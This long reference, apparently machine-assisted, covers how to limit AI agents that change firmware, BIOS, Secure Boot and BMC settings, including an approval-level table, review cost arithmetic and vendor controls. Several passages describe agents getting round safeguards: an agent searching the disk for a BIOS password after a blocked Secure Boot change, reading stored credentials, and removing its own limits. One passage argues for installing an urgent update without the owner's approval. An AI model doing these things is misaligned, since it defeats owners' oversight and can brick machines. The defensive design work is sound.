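An administrator usually repairs a remote server through its BMC, so a wrong network address on the BMC cuts off the connection needed to correct it. A bad boot loader leaves that connection intact. The best protection is a recovery method that the change cannot affect.

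The question about protections covers changes that weaken security without breaking anything. Turning off Secure Boot, for example, is easy to reverse, so a rule based on reversibility alone would allow it. Changes to the agent's own limits are worse, because an agent that removes a BIOS password or creates a BMC account can get around later checks. Under the framework in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), only people may disable a control or widen the range of actions a machine may take alone.

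The number of machines an agent manages matters because one mistaken plan can affect them all. The delay before a failure appears also matters, since late failures are harder to trace. If a fan is set too slow, the problem shows up within minutes or hours, but a bad boot entry may have no effect until the machine restarts weeks later, when nobody is likely to connect the failure with the agent.

If an interface is undocumented, neither the agent nor the reviewer can know what a command will do. A person asked to approve Copilot's commands on the Surface laptop could only have guessed at their effects. The lack of documentation is therefore a reason to withhold access altogether rather than require approval.

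Other sources use somewhat different criteria. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* uses consequence, reversibility, time pressure, exposure to attackers, and whether an independent check of the result exists. Time pressure is rarely decisive for firmware, since most changes other than urgent security updates can wait an hour. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the agent's confidence and the novelty of the action. A novelty criterion would probably have flagged Copilot's scripts. Confidence is a weaker guide, because an agent can be sure of a wrong guess.

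### Five levels of control

The answers place each change at one of five levels:

- Free: the agent acts without a special record.
- Logged: the agent acts, and a system that it cannot edit records the old and new values.
- One approval: one person consents to the specific change beforehand.
- Dual authorisation: two people must consent before the change takes effect.
- Not available: the agent's account lacks the right. The agent can still write out the steps for a person to carry out.

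A change needs no approval, though it may be logged, if software can undo it and a failure would not stop the machine from starting. A change needs one approval if recovery might require someone at the machine or if it weakens a protection. The same change needs dual authorisation when it goes to many identical machines. A change is not available to the agent if it removes a limit on the agent, destroys keys, can damage hardware or uses an undocumented interface.

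The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and no agency or manufacturer has endorsed it.

| Change | One machine | Many identical machines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read settings, versions and logs through a documented interface | Free | Free | Changes nothing |
| Adjust screen brightness through the operating system | Free | Free | Visible at once and easy to undo |
| Adjust a fan curve within the manufacturer's limits | Logged | One approval | Easy to undo, but heat can wear out parts slowly |
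| Change a kernel parameter in the running system, with no effect on security | Logged | One approval | A restart restores the old value |
| Choose a different boot target for the next restart only | Logged | One approval | The firmware then returns to the usual order |
| Change the permanent boot order | One approval | Dual authorisation | Fails at a restart, when the agent cannot run |
| Edit the boot loader or the kernel parameters it passes on | One approval | Dual authorisation | Fails at a restart, when the agent cannot run |
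| Turn off virtualisation | One approval | Dual authorisation | Can also turn off memory isolation |
| Turn off memory isolation | One approval | Dual authorisation | Weakens a protection without visible effect |
| Turn Secure Boot on or off | One approval | Dual authorisation | "On" can block the boot loader, and "off" weakens a protection |
| Install an official Secure Boot key or deny-list update | One approval | Dual authorisation | Can lock the disk or block the boot loader |
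| Replace the Platform Key or add a self-made key | Not available | Not available | Changes who decides what may boot |
| Suspend disk encryption until the next restart | One approval | Dual authorisation | Weakens a protection, usually for an update |
| Install the manufacturer's BIOS update | One approval | Dual authorisation | Often irreversible, and recovery depends on the BIOS |
| Downgrade the BIOS | One approval | Dual authorisation | Brings back old weaknesses and can fail like an update |
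| Update BMC firmware or change its network settings | One approval | Dual authorisation | Remote recovery depends on the BMC |
| Restart while low-level changes are waiting | One approval | Dual authorisation | Last chance to cancel them |
| Create BMC accounts or change their rights | Not available | Not available | The agent could give itself more access |
| Set, change or remove a BIOS password | Not available | Not available | Removes a limit on the agent or locks out the owner |
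| Clear the TPM | Not available | Not available | Destroys keys |
| Change processor voltage within the documented range | One approval | Dual authorisation | Can cause crashes and silent errors |
| Change processor voltage beyond that range | Not available | Not available | Can destroy the processor |
| Send raw commands to a controller or delete an unidentified firmware variable | Not available | Not available | Nobody can predict the effect |
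| Edit the change log or these levels | Not available | Not available | Removes a limit on the agent |

Some of these placements are debatable. A bank might reasonably bar all agents from turning off Secure Boot, while someone who reinstalls Linux every week may find even one approval tiresome. One approval can cover several related steps if the request lists them all. For example, one request could list suspending BitLocker, updating the BIOS and restarting the machine.

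### When a review is worth its cost

The levels are defaults, and a simple calculation helps with the borderline cases. Let p be the chance that a change is bad and L the loss if it goes ahead. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a share r of bad changes reduces it to (1 − r) × p × L, but the review costs c and the delay costs d. Reviewing is therefore cheaper on average when

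r × p × L > c + d

As an illustration, suppose an agent is about to install a BIOS update on one laptop, and the update has a 1% chance of bricking it. A new motherboard and the lost working time would cost $1,500. If the agent asks first, the owner would catch half of the bad updates, perhaps by searching for complaints about that version. Asking therefore saves 0.5 × 0.01 × $1,500, or $7.50 on average. If reading the request costs $2 of the owner's time and the delay costs $1, asking is worthwhile by $4.50.

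For a fan curve change with a 2% chance of causing a $50 problem, the same review would save 50 cents on average but cost $3, so a log entry is enough.

Now suppose the BIOS update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, and waiting a day carries a 1% chance of a break-in costing $1,500. The delay then costs $15 on average, which is more than the review saves. On these numbers, the agent should install the update without waiting for the owner.

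#### The same update on 2,000 servers

If the 2,000 servers failed independently, a 1% failure rate would break about 20 of them at each update. Repairs at $1,500 each would cost $30,000, and spare capacity would probably keep the service running. But identical servers with the same firmware are more likely to fail together. In the extreme case, 99 updates out of 100 cause no trouble and one breaks all 2,000 servers.

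A 1% chance of a $3 million repair bill still averages $30,000 per update, but the simultaneous failure also stops the service. If the outage costs another $5 million, L is $8 million and the expected loss is $80,000 per update. A reviewer who catches half of the bad updates saves an average of $40,000 per update. Two hours of an engineer's time might cost $200 and a day's delay $2,000, so the review saves far more than it costs. It would still save more than it costs if the engineer caught only 3% of bad updates, whereas the laptop's owner has to catch more than 20%.

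The same arithmetic explains why the table reserves dual authorisation for groups of machines. Suppose a second reviewer costs as much as the first and catches a fifth of what the first one misses. On the laptop, the second review would save another $1.50 but cost $3. On the servers, it would save another $8,000 and cost $2,200.

These are averages, so a small company that could not survive an $8 million loss should ask for a review even when a review isn't worthwhile on average. The inputs are also uncertain, because nobody has measured p for agents that change firmware, and r depends on the reviewer's knowledge and the quality of the request.

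Whether a review is worthwhile also depends on how many other requests the reviewer gets. If dozens of trivial prompts reduced the laptop owner's catch rate from 50% to 10%, reviewing the BIOS update would save only $1.50, less than the $3 it costs. Assessing a new kind of prompt on its own therefore leaves out the losses it causes by making other reviews less effective.

### The case against broad rules

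People who argue for fewer approvals have good evidence that frequent prompts wear reviewers down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes users who approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent moving, no longer paying attention to what they are approving. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), requests that are too frequent or rushed make reviews worse and remove much of the benefit of delegating the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* goes further, claiming that approving a high volume of actions one by one catches fewer errors than checking a sample of well-limited actions afterwards. Sampling afterwards is a poor substitute for prior approval when an action could brick the machine, but it would suit the changes the table marks as logged.

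Users can also switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still supervising it in some way. But interrupting the agent gives little protection for firmware changes, because a write can finish in less than a second.

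Firmware security updates close holes that attackers can use below the operating system, and those holes stay open while requests for approval go unanswered. Some updates have a deadline, as the replacement of the Secure Boot certificates did. An approval rule for agents is also easy to criticise when Windows Update can install the same BIOS without asking. A sensible policy would leave routine updates to the manufacturer's normal installer and require approval before an agent installs one any other way.

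### The case against narrow rules

A rule that covered only irreversible actions would interrupt people far less than one that covered every action. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of almost a million tool calls by agents appeared irreversible. Claude classified each call separately because Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions. Anthropic also found that 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, which means many users already accept some supervision.

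Dangerous changes at this layer often look harmless. A filter for words such as "flash" or "BIOS" would not have blocked the Surface owner's request. The table therefore sorts changes by interface as well as by purpose. Changing the brightness through Windows needs no authorisation, but an agent may not send raw commands to a controller for any purpose.

Narrow rules can also miss a harmful sequence. Suppose an agent suspends disk encryption indefinitely to avoid a recovery prompt, turns off Secure Boot to load a driver, and later adds a boot entry for a diagnostic tool. Each step has a plausible reason and is easy to reverse, but together they let the machine run altered boot software and unlock its disk without the TPM's check. A reviewer who sees the three requests in different weeks may well approve them all.

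Waghmare and Sufi tested one defence against sequences of actions, though for data leaks rather than firmware. Their session guard tracks what an agent has done. Once the agent has read data, any tool that could send data out moves to the strictest class unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. The guard would have required approval at all 29, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing would have required it at 18.

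The guard caught 11 more cases than the simpler rule and produced only nine more prompts across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 compared with 1,895). All 11 came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that choice. The result also doesn't show how people would have answered the prompts.

A similar guard for firmware could track the protections that an agent has weakened and show the reviewer the full list with each new request. In the example above, the reviewer would see that Secure Boot was off and disk encryption was suspended when considering the request for a boot entry. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would need little more than the log that the table already requires.

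For urgent updates, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests that an accountable person decide in advance which actions a machine may take alone and within what limits, and that people audit the results afterwards. These should normally be actions that the organisation can reverse in a tolerable time, which rules out many BIOS updates. For those updates, an administrator could still approve one BIOS version for one laptop model as soon as the manufacturer releases it, provided the recovery key is stored off the machine. The agent could then install that version without asking, which would remove most of the delay, but it would need approval for any other version.

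## Controls built into the firmware and the operating system

Firmware and operating systems already contain several controls that can limit an agent, though engineers built most of them to keep out malware, years before anyone gave an agent an administrator's account. Some block even an administrator's account completely. Others work only if the owner has turned them on, and a few prevent only accidental changes.

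### Signed firmware updates

An agent that installs a BIOS update passes the firmware a file containing the new BIOS code, called an image. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011) describes the checks that should follow. The US standards institute NIST issued the guidelines as SP 800-147, and Dell adopted them the same year.

The manufacturer signs each firmware image with a private key. The computer keeps the matching public key and the code that verifies signatures in a protected area called the root of trust for update. If anyone has altered the image, even by one byte, the signature no longer matches and the firmware must refuse it. Cooper and colleagues require signatures with at least 112 bits of security, so forging one would take roughly 2^112 steps.

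Administrator rights do not let an agent forge the manufacturer's signature, so it cannot install a BIOS that it wrote itself or that was corrupted during download. It can still install anything the manufacturer has signed.

A signature check also accepts old versions, because a signature stays valid after the manufacturer discovers a flaw in the code. Cooper and colleagues call a return to an authentic but vulnerable BIOS "a particularly insidious attack". They require the signature check, but only recommend that the firmware reject any version number that isn't higher than the installed one. Dell ships its business PCs with downgrades allowed. An owner can forbid them, and after that only someone at the keyboard can allow them again.

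The manufacturer's signature shows where an update came from, but not whether the owner wants it. Cooper and colleagues describe a feature for high-security organisations in which the firmware also requires a signature made with the organisation's own key, and rejects any update or downgrade without one. This second signature shows that the organisation has approved that particular version. They add that several people should control the private key jointly, which amounts to dual authorisation. Firmware makers may leave this feature out, so buyers who want it have to ask for it.

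The guidelines also cover only the BIOS code in the computer's main flash chip. They exclude firmware stored anywhere else and the settings that the BIOS reads from non-volatile memory. A computer could meet every requirement and still contain an embedded controller like the Surface laptop's, which stored whatever it received. Dell goes further on its own machines, where the BIOS verifies the signature on new controller firmware and blocks direct access to that firmware while the computer runs. The controller then verifies the signature again with its own keys.

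### Flash write protection

A signature check achieves little if a program can write to the flash chip some other way. In 1998 the CIH virus, also called Chernobyl, tried to overwrite the BIOS directly on computers with a common chipset.

Modern firmware closes this route by setting the hardware to refuse writes to the BIOS code from ordinary programs and drivers. It sets this lock before it runs any code that an outsider could have changed. Cooper and colleagues extend the ban to writes from every other component, including devices that can access memory without going through the main processor.

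The firmware cannot make the whole chip read-only, because the chip also stores the firmware variables. Glasklar Teknik's *So you want to dabble with custom Secure Boot keys?* explains that a region of the chip stays writable for them. On many PCs, the firmware handles writes to this region in System Management Mode, a processor mode with more privileges than the operating system has.

Dell acknowledges that dozens of vulnerabilities in code running in that mode have been published across the industry. Since 2015, the company has moved the decision about BIOS code into hardware on its Intel machines, where the chipset verifies each write with keys that the manufacturer has fused into it. According to a comment in Intel's sample code for checking variable updates, the check breaks if the platform fails to protect the flash chip and the memory this mode uses.

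An agent with administrator rights cannot remove a write-protection lock that the firmware has set correctly unless it exploits a flaw. Researchers did this in 2009 by getting an unsigned part of an update package to run before the lock was in place. Such exploits don't happen by accident, so write protection is a strong defence against an agent's mistakes.

### Signed firmware variables

The four Secure Boot variables have their own gate. A program that wants to change one of them calls a firmware function named SetVariable and supplies the new contents, a timestamp and a signature. The signature covers a hash of everything that matters about the change:

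signed hash = hash(variable name, vendor identifier, attributes, timestamp, new contents)

The firmware recomputes this hash from the request. Because the variable's name is part of it, nobody can reuse a signature for the allow list on the deny list. The firmware then applies two tests to an update that replaces a variable's contents:

1. Does the signature come from a key with authority over this variable?
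2. Is the new timestamp later than the one stored with the variable?

The timestamp prevents replay, where someone resubmits an old but genuine update. Suppose an agent finds January's signed deny list on a machine that already has June's longer list. The January signature is still valid, so without the timestamp check the agent could reinstall the shorter list and let a vulnerable boot loader run again.

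The UEFI Forum, the industry body that maintains the UEFI standard, lists in *Services Runtime Services Test* what correct firmware must reject: the same update sent twice, an old timestamp, altered data, and data signed with another key. Owners of Linux machines can run similar checks with the tool described in Ubuntu Wiki's *Firmware Test Suite*.

A hierarchy of keys controls who can change the Secure Boot variables, with the Platform Key at the top. According to UEFI Forum's *Secure Boot and Driver Signing*, replacing or deleting the Platform Key requires a signature made with the current one. AWS's *How UEFI Secure Boot works with Amazon EC2 instances* describes the same rule for rented virtual servers. The manufacturer and Microsoft normally hold the private keys, so an agent on the machine cannot sign changes to the variables.

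In setup mode, the state of a machine with no Platform Key, the firmware accepts new Key Exchange Keys without its usual signature check, and a new Platform Key needs only a signature made with its own private key. The machine leaves setup mode as soon as someone installs a Platform Key. An owner who clears the keys to install their own, and then asks an agent to finish the job, lets the agent choose the Platform Key, which is at the top of the key hierarchy. If the agent generates the key pair and loses the private key, the owner has to start again from the BIOS menu.

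Secure Boot's signature check also fails if the private key is public. In the PKfail incident, manufacturers shipped devices with test keys that firmware suppliers had meant only for development, and some of the matching private keys had leaked. The NSA advises owners to check new machines for such keys. It also notes that Secure Boot enforces nothing in setup mode.

Most firmware variables have no signature check, so an agent running as root, the Linux administrator account, can usually rewrite the boot order or delete a boot entry.

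### Firmware passwords

PC firmware commonly offers two passwords. Someone must type the system password before the computer starts, so it does not limit an agent that is already running. The administrator password protects the settings. Linux exposes both through the firmware-attributes interface. According to the Linux kernel documentation, once an administrator password is set on a Dell, HP or Lenovo machine, every change to a BIOS setting through this interface requires it.

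A program writes the password to a file called current_password, writes the new setting, and then clears the password file. The password file is write-only, so an agent cannot read what another program put there. But if a management script supplies the password and fails to clear it, the session stays open, and an agent with root access could probably change settings without learning the password.

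Far more often, the agent will find the BIOS password where an administrator has left it, in a deployment script, configuration file or shell history that root can read. A password that the agent can read does not protect the settings, and it may make things worse because the owner believes they are protected.

Typing the password into a chat with the agent has much the same effect. The owner means to approve one change, but the password works for any setting until somebody replaces it, and a copy may remain in the conversation's log. If a change needs the password, the owner should enter it in the BIOS menu or in a separate program that the agent can neither read nor control.

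If a machine has no BIOS administrator password, an agent can generally set one. The owner may then be locked out of the BIOS settings because the password existed only in the agent's session. Setting the password first prevents this and protects the settings. On Dell machines, the same password also covers BIOS upgrades and downgrades.

Whether a BIOS password blocks a change depends on the interface used to make it. On many machines, the password does not prevent changes to the boot order made through efivarfs, which bypasses the settings interface.

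### Settings changes signed with a certificate

Signed settings changes remove the need to bring a secret to the machine. The firmware stores a public key, and the organisation keeps the private key on a separate signing server. To change a setting, a program on the computer must present a signature from that server to the firmware. An agent that searches the whole disk will therefore find nothing that lets it sign a change.

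HP's version is called Sure Admin. The Linux interface to the underlying HP system uses two keys. The endorsement key controls who may install a signing key, and the signing key authorises changes to settings, so an organisation can replace a signing key without giving up control of the machine. The interface also reports a nonce, a number that protocols use to stop someone resending an old signed command.

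Microsoft's Device Firmware Configuration Interface (DFCI) works on a similar principle. Microsoft's device management service, Intune, sends signed settings to the firmware of PCs that an organisation has enrolled. The organisation can also stop people from changing those settings in the BIOS menu, so a local administrator, whether a person or an AI agent, has no more control over them than an ordinary user.

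Lenovo supports certificates on systems from 2025 onward. Its Linux interface requires two signatures for each settings change, one to prove the administrator's authority and one to save the change. An organisation can install a certificate only if the machine already has a supervisor password, Lenovo's name for the administrator password.

Removing the certificate requires a signature, but it leaves the machine with no administrator authentication, so anyone can change its settings. An administrator could easily miss this risk. The documentation describes a separate command that switches back to a password. An agent with a signed request to "remove the certificate" could therefore leave every setting open to anyone while doing exactly what somebody had approved.

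If the signing server signs whatever an authenticated computer sends, and the agent can use that computer's login, the agent has the same standing authorisation that a password stored in a script would give it. The server acts as an approval gate only when a person, or a rule that the agent cannot edit, decides whether to release each signature.

### Physical presence

Some firmware accepts changes only from someone physically at the machine. Cooper and colleagues allow an optional local update route that has this requirement and can install a BIOS without the normal signature check. They want it used only for the first installation and for recovery from corruption that a signed update cannot fix, and they suggest a password or a motherboard jumper as extra protection. NIST (2014) applies the same principles to servers.

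Dell blocks some changes from being made remotely, such as changing the Secure Boot setting or clearing the TPM. These are nearly the same changes that an agent should never make alone. Replacing the Secure Boot keys also requires someone at the machine. A Dell owner gets this protection without setting up a signing server.

Linux has a comparable step in shim, a small program that most distributions start through and that keeps its own list of trusted keys. An administrator's request to trust a new key or stop checking signatures waits until the next restart, when shim prompts for confirmation on the screen before the operating system loads. An agent can make the request, but its session ends before the prompt appears.

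A key press does not prove that someone is in the room, because server BMCs and some remote-control devices for desktop PCs can send key presses over a network. Firmware that accepts any keyboard cannot distinguish these from key presses made in person. A jumper or a held button on the case is harder to imitate remotely.

The main drawback of requiring physical presence is the labour. HP's 2026 workaround required someone to press F10 on each affected machine, and an organisation with thousands of PCs will look for ways to avoid that. Physical presence suits rare and severe changes, but signed settings are usually better for a fleet.

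### Protections in the Linux kernel

The operating system can block a request before it reaches the firmware. The simplest example is a flag that Linux's developers put on efivarfs files after accidental deletions bricked some machines.

The flag does not cover every variable. According to the Linux kernel documentation, deleting non-standard variables triggered the firmware bugs, so the well-known standard variables do not have the flag. The boot order is a standard variable, so its file is unprotected by the flag. If an agent running as root gets a "not permitted" error on a flagged file, it may clear the flag as a routine troubleshooting step.

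Kernel lockdown, added to Linux in 2019, is a stronger barrier. To guard against a hostile root user, it stops root from altering the running kernel. It blocks drivers without a trusted signature, direct writes to physical memory and most raw access to hardware ports. An administrator can tighten lockdown while the system runs but can only loosen it by restarting. Server BMCs have a separate setting with the same name.

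Lockdown stops an agent running as root from loading a driver it has written, which could give it access to almost any controller. The agent has to use the interfaces that trusted drivers already provide. However, lockdown checks only the interfaces where developers have added a test, and a trusted driver that forwards raw commands to a controller can still do so. Lockdown also does not block ordinary writes to firmware variables or BIOS settings, which are legitimate administrative tasks.

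Many distributions turn lockdown on automatically when Secure Boot is on. Turning off Secure Boot then turns off lockdown too, so an agent that gets Secure Boot disabled to load one driver can load any driver after the restart.

### An agent tries to turn off Secure Boot

Suppose the owner of a Linux laptop asks an AI agent running as root to get an old wireless card working. The card's driver has no trusted signature, and the agent concludes that Secure Boot is blocking it. The laptop's manufacturer lets software change the Secure Boot setting.

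The agent first tries to change the variable that reports whether Secure Boot is on, but the firmware computes this value at start-up and does not accept writes to it. The agent then tries to delete the Platform Key, which would put the machine into setup mode. The firmware rejects the request because it lacks a signature from the current Platform Key. Both attempts fail on any correctly built machine with a Platform Key, however the owner has configured it.

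The third route is the BIOS settings interface, where protection depends on whether the owner has set an administrator password. Without one, the agent can write "Disable" to the Secure Boot file, and the firmware accepts the change without the owner's confirmation. The interface then shows that a change is waiting for a restart, which is the owner's last chance to notice it.

If a password is set, the same write fails because the agent has not authenticated. A well-behaved agent reports the failure and asks the owner what to do, but a persistent one searches for the password and may find it within seconds if the company's setup script is still on the disk. The second attempt then succeeds, and the firmware cannot distinguish it from a change by the administrator. The owner can prevent this by keeping the password in a password manager on another device and typing it in the BIOS menu.

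When changes to settings must be signed with a certificate, the agent can't find the private key by searching the disk, because it was never stored there. The agent can only send a request to the signing server. If a person reviews the request, they may point out that the owner could have the driver signed with a key that shim trusts and leave Secure Boot unchanged. If the server signs requests automatically, the agent can change the setting almost as easily as on the machine with no password.

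On a Dell business PC, the third route would fail in all three situations because only someone in the BIOS menu can turn off Secure Boot. The agent could still write out the steps for the owner.

### A genuine update that does not suit the machine

Signatures are most effective against forgery, which has played little part in the accidents so far. HP's faulty BIOS updates of April 2026 came from HP through the official channel, so they would have passed even a perfect signature check. A genuine update would also pass if an agent chose it at the wrong moment or for a machine in an unusual state.

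Yao and Brogan (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, describe a gap of this kind in the UEFI standard itself. The industry is preparing to move Secure Boot to signature algorithms that quantum computers should not be able to break. At present, if someone installs a key whose algorithm the firmware does not support, SetVariable reports success even though the firmware cannot use the key and its later checks of boot software fail. An agent that reads the success code would reasonably conclude that the change had worked.

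The UEFI Forum issued proposals for comment in April 2026 but had not yet approved them. Under these proposals, firmware would reject a key it cannot process, return an error and leave the existing key in place. It would also publish a table of the algorithms it supports, which a program could read before trying to change a key. These changes would catch one kind of mismatch, between a key and the firmware that has to process it.

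Even a signed deny-list update can cause problems. After researchers found the BootHole flaw in several generations of the GRUB boot loader, the deny list had to grow to block the vulnerable versions. The update is safe on a machine with a new GRUB, but it can block the only boot loader on a machine that still starts with an old one. Some older devices also lacked the memory to store all the new entries.

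A commenter at a Microsoft Tech Community event described a rarer fault on some very old machines, where any variable update could brick the computer if the space for variables was nearly full. This is one person's recollection of old reports, but it fits the pattern. Because any update could trigger the fault, only a check of the free space for variables would have shown the danger.

None of the signature checks covers the exact model, the installed versions or the free space, so an agent should confirm all three before it asks for approval, even when an update comes from the manufacturer.

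### A modified laptop and five peripherals

Two cases from 2026 show how much people can now do with an AI's help when a check is weak or missing. In both, a person chose the target and wanted the change.

The owner of an HP laptop used Claude Code and a flash programmer to modify its locked firmware, gaining access to 55 hidden settings and four hidden menu tabs. TechRadar points out that the laptop's RSA-2048 cryptography was not broken, although the headline of Tyson (2026), *AI enthusiast mods BIOS with Claude Code*, credited AI with defeating the signature checks. The laptop's checking code was part of the same rewritable firmware it was supposed to protect, a known weakness in machines whose hardware does not verify the firmware first.

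Repair specialists had used this approach for years. The agent contributed the analysis of one particular model, which had previously taken too much expert time to be worthwhile for an ordinary laptop. The owner warned that the result might not work even on similar HP models, and the modified machine remains more exposed to malicious firmware.

In the second case, Chaz Schlarp, a senior security engineer at Amazon, used Claude Opus to examine a webcam, a microphone, a monitor, a video capture stick and a small studio light. TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* reports that only the light had any real defence against modified firmware, and Schlarp got past it easily. The project took just under 100 prompts and 13 hours of largely unattended work by the model. Schlarp also showed that modified firmware could keep a webcam's recording light off while the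 camera was running.

Five devices chosen by one engineer can't support an estimate of how many peripherals lack protection, but they do show that controls on a computer's BIOS, such as its password and Secure Boot keys, don't protect the firmware in USB devices. A webcam usually accepts new firmware over the same cable that carries its pictures, so an agent needs no flash programmer and nobody has to open the case. Until manufacturers add signature checks to these devices, the only practical control is for the operating system to deny the agent's account access to them.

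### Owner control and the case for locks

Repairers and hobbyists object that every lock described here can also keep out the person who bought the machine. A second-hand laptop with a forgotten BIOS password may end up as scrap even though all its parts work. TechRadar notes that right-to-repair rules in the EU and several US states have not directly addressed firmware. Schlarp, who works in security, looks forward to being able to add features to a webcam as easily as to a Linux program.

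Owner control can also improve security. *Key Management*, a slide from Debian's 2026 conference, notes that the owners of most machines can change the list of trusted keys, and the NSA publishes instructions for doing so. An organisation that trusts only its own boot software is safer than one that accepts everything Microsoft has signed. A lock that only the manufacturer could open would prevent organisations from restricting the list in this way.

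One argument for locks is that a firmware infection survives a new operating system and even a new disk, and antivirus software is unlikely to detect it. Schlarp is also worried, and now assumes that any attached device could carry malicious firmware, which used to require the resources of a state. Schlarp thinks it is a small step from there to malware that automatically modifies the accessories around an infected computer.

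For agents, the conflict is less serious than this suggests. The purpose is to stop a program with administrator rights from making certain changes from a shell, and a lock that a person at the machine can open does this without taking anything away from the owner. Darcy would have lost nothing by having to hold down a button on the Surface laptop, and that requirement would probably have saved it.

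A thief can also press a button meant to confirm that someone is at the machine, so a laptop that travels needs a password as well. Signed settings give control to whoever holds the private key, who may no longer be the owner. If a company sells its old laptops without first removing its certificates, the buyers cannot change those settings.

Manufacturers can help locked-out owners regain access, but others may exploit the same method. Dell's support staff will give a customer who proves ownership a master password that works on only one machine and must be typed at its keyboard. Unauthorised websites use the reverse-engineered algorithm for older models to generate passwords that often work. Dell has since redesigned the feature and lets customers disable it, but Dell cannot help customers who disable it and then lose their own password. Most owners who are worried only about agents are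 better off leaving the master password enabled, because an agent cannot type at the BIOS prompt.

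## Controls in remote server management

Requests to a BMC bypass the server's operating system, so the limits on an agent that uses this route have to come from the BMC, the software that manages groups of servers, or the agent's login. Server makers offer several such controls, but an agent with a full administrator's login can switch most of them off.

### How a BIOS change travels through Redfish

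A program that uses Redfish sends ordinary web requests. GET reads data, PATCH changes part of it, POST creates something or starts an action, and DELETE removes something. Changing one BIOS setting normally takes at least four requests.

The program first logs in by posting a username and password to the BMC, which returns a session token that the program attaches to its later requests, according to Supermicro's *Redfish User Guide 5.1*. The program then reads the current BIOS settings. In HPE's *Redfish examples*, an HPE server replies with a list of the settings and their values, and a link to a second object for pending settings. The program writes its change to the pending object because the first object only reports the current configuration.

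To increase cooling on an HPE server, an agent sends a PATCH request that changes the ThermalConfig setting to IncreasedCooling. The BIOS applies the new value only when the server restarts, so the agent then posts a reset request.

| Step | Request | Privilege | Effect on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | POST a username and password | A valid account | None |
| Read the current settings | GET | Login | None |
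| Write the new value | PATCH to the pending settings | Configure | None until the restart |
| Restart | POST a reset action | Configure | The BIOS applies the new value |
| Check the result | GET | Login | None |

In an example in Dell's *iDRAC9 System Lockdown* (2023), the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) answers a PATCH request with "202 Accepted" and the address of a job that will run when the server restarts. That code means only that the BMC has received the request, so an agent should check the job's result after the restart before it reports success.

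The Configure privilege is very broad. HPE's example of a BIOS change, filling in the administrator's name, email address and phone number, is nearly harmless, but changing the Secure Boot setting or restarting the server requires the same minimum privilege. The Redfish standard's own roles separate a few more actions. An Operator can change BIOS settings and restart the server, but cannot create accounts or reconfigure the BMC. This keeps an agent with that role from giving itself more access, but no standard role lets it change the phone number without also letting it change the Secure Boot setting. A control that separates these two changes has to inspect the contents of each request.

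A person should review a settings change before the agent writes it, because pending settings take effect at the next restart, whoever causes it. A technician who restarts the server a month later to replace a disk will also apply any changes the agent left pending. If the review takes place between the write and the restart instead, it should at least happen before anyone else uses the machine.

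Some changes take effect without a restart. HPE's servers, for example, offer a similar choice of cooling levels in the BIOS and in the chassis's thermal settings. A change in the BIOS needs a restart, but a change in the thermal settings takes effect immediately, so an authorisation check applied only at restart would miss it.

HPE also lets a caller disable a fallback temperature sensor, which guides the fans when a main sensor fails. The reply confirming that the sensor is off also warns of "loss of thermal protection" and possible damage to the system, so an agent would see the warning only after making the change.

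Supermicro lets the caller either start a BIOS update as soon as the upload finishes, by marking it "Immediate", or hold the file until a second request starts the installation. Holding the file leaves time for an approval. The second request carries no parameters, so the reviewer has to check which file is waiting.

### Tools that connect agents to servers

Agents can send these requests from a shell, but many people connect their agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a small program that offers the model a list of named tools, chosen by the server's author, and turns each call into a request to another system.

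Stacklok's *mcp-redfish* describes a program with two read-only tools, list_servers and get_resource_data, which an agent can use to check a server's health, temperature or firmware version. The program in Playbooks' *Redfish MCP Server* has general tools for POST, PATCH and DELETE requests, along with tools that upload a firmware image, install it and power-cycle the machine. An agent connected to it with an administrator's login could do most of what the table of changes in this reference reserves for people. Glama's *Best Dell MCP Servers* lists a program for an older generation of Dell's BMC in which power control and configuration changes are optional.

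All three kinds of program are useful. A team that wants an agent to find out why a server is overheating needs only the reading tools. Installing the full set would add a good deal of risk for no benefit. The names are similar enough that an administrator could easily install the wrong one.

HPE has taken the cautious approach with its own MCP servers for GreenLake, the cloud platform its customers use to manage their equipment. In *Bringing AI assistants to GreenLake with MCP Servers*, Silva (2025) explains that HPE included only GET operations so that even a misconfigured program could not modify infrastructure. In January 2026, *GreenLake MCP servers* (Nersisyan and Silva, 2026) listed write operations among HPE's next steps, but in June HPE still described all of the programs as read-only by design. They covered devices, users, subscriptions and audit logs, among other things, but not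 Compute Ops Management, the HPE service that updates and restarts servers.

HPE's programs have a "dynamic" mode, meant for large interfaces, in which a single tool called invoke_dynamic_tool carries out every operation. This is harmless while all the operations are reads. If HPE added write operations, a rule that approves or blocks tools by name could not distinguish a device listing from a firmware update in this mode.

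A read-only program may also use a login that allows changes. Silva says each user connects with personal credentials and the user's existing role applies. Under HPE's setup instructions, the user stores the secret part of those credentials in a configuration file on their computer. An agent that also has a shell on that computer can read the file and send its own requests to HPE's interface, with whatever rights the user's role allows. The owner can prevent the agent from making changes this way by creating the credentials under a view-only role.

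Some community tools store an administrator's password. PyPI's *MCP server for Dell OpenManage Enterprise server management*, for example, recommends keeping the administrator's name and password for Dell's fleet-management software in a file that only its owner's account can read. This protects the password from other people on the computer, but an agent usually runs under the owner's account, so it can read the file too.

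### Lockdown modes

A lockdown mode on a server's BMC freezes the server's configuration. Dell's version, on its iDRAC9 controllers, blocks configuration changes and firmware updates through the web page, Redfish and the racadm command-line tool. Even full administrators have read-only access until someone turns the mode off. The mode also blocks firmware downgrades and the creation or removal of BMC users. It requires a paid Dell licence. Dell promotes it partly as protection against configuration "drift", where servers that should be identical gradually become different.

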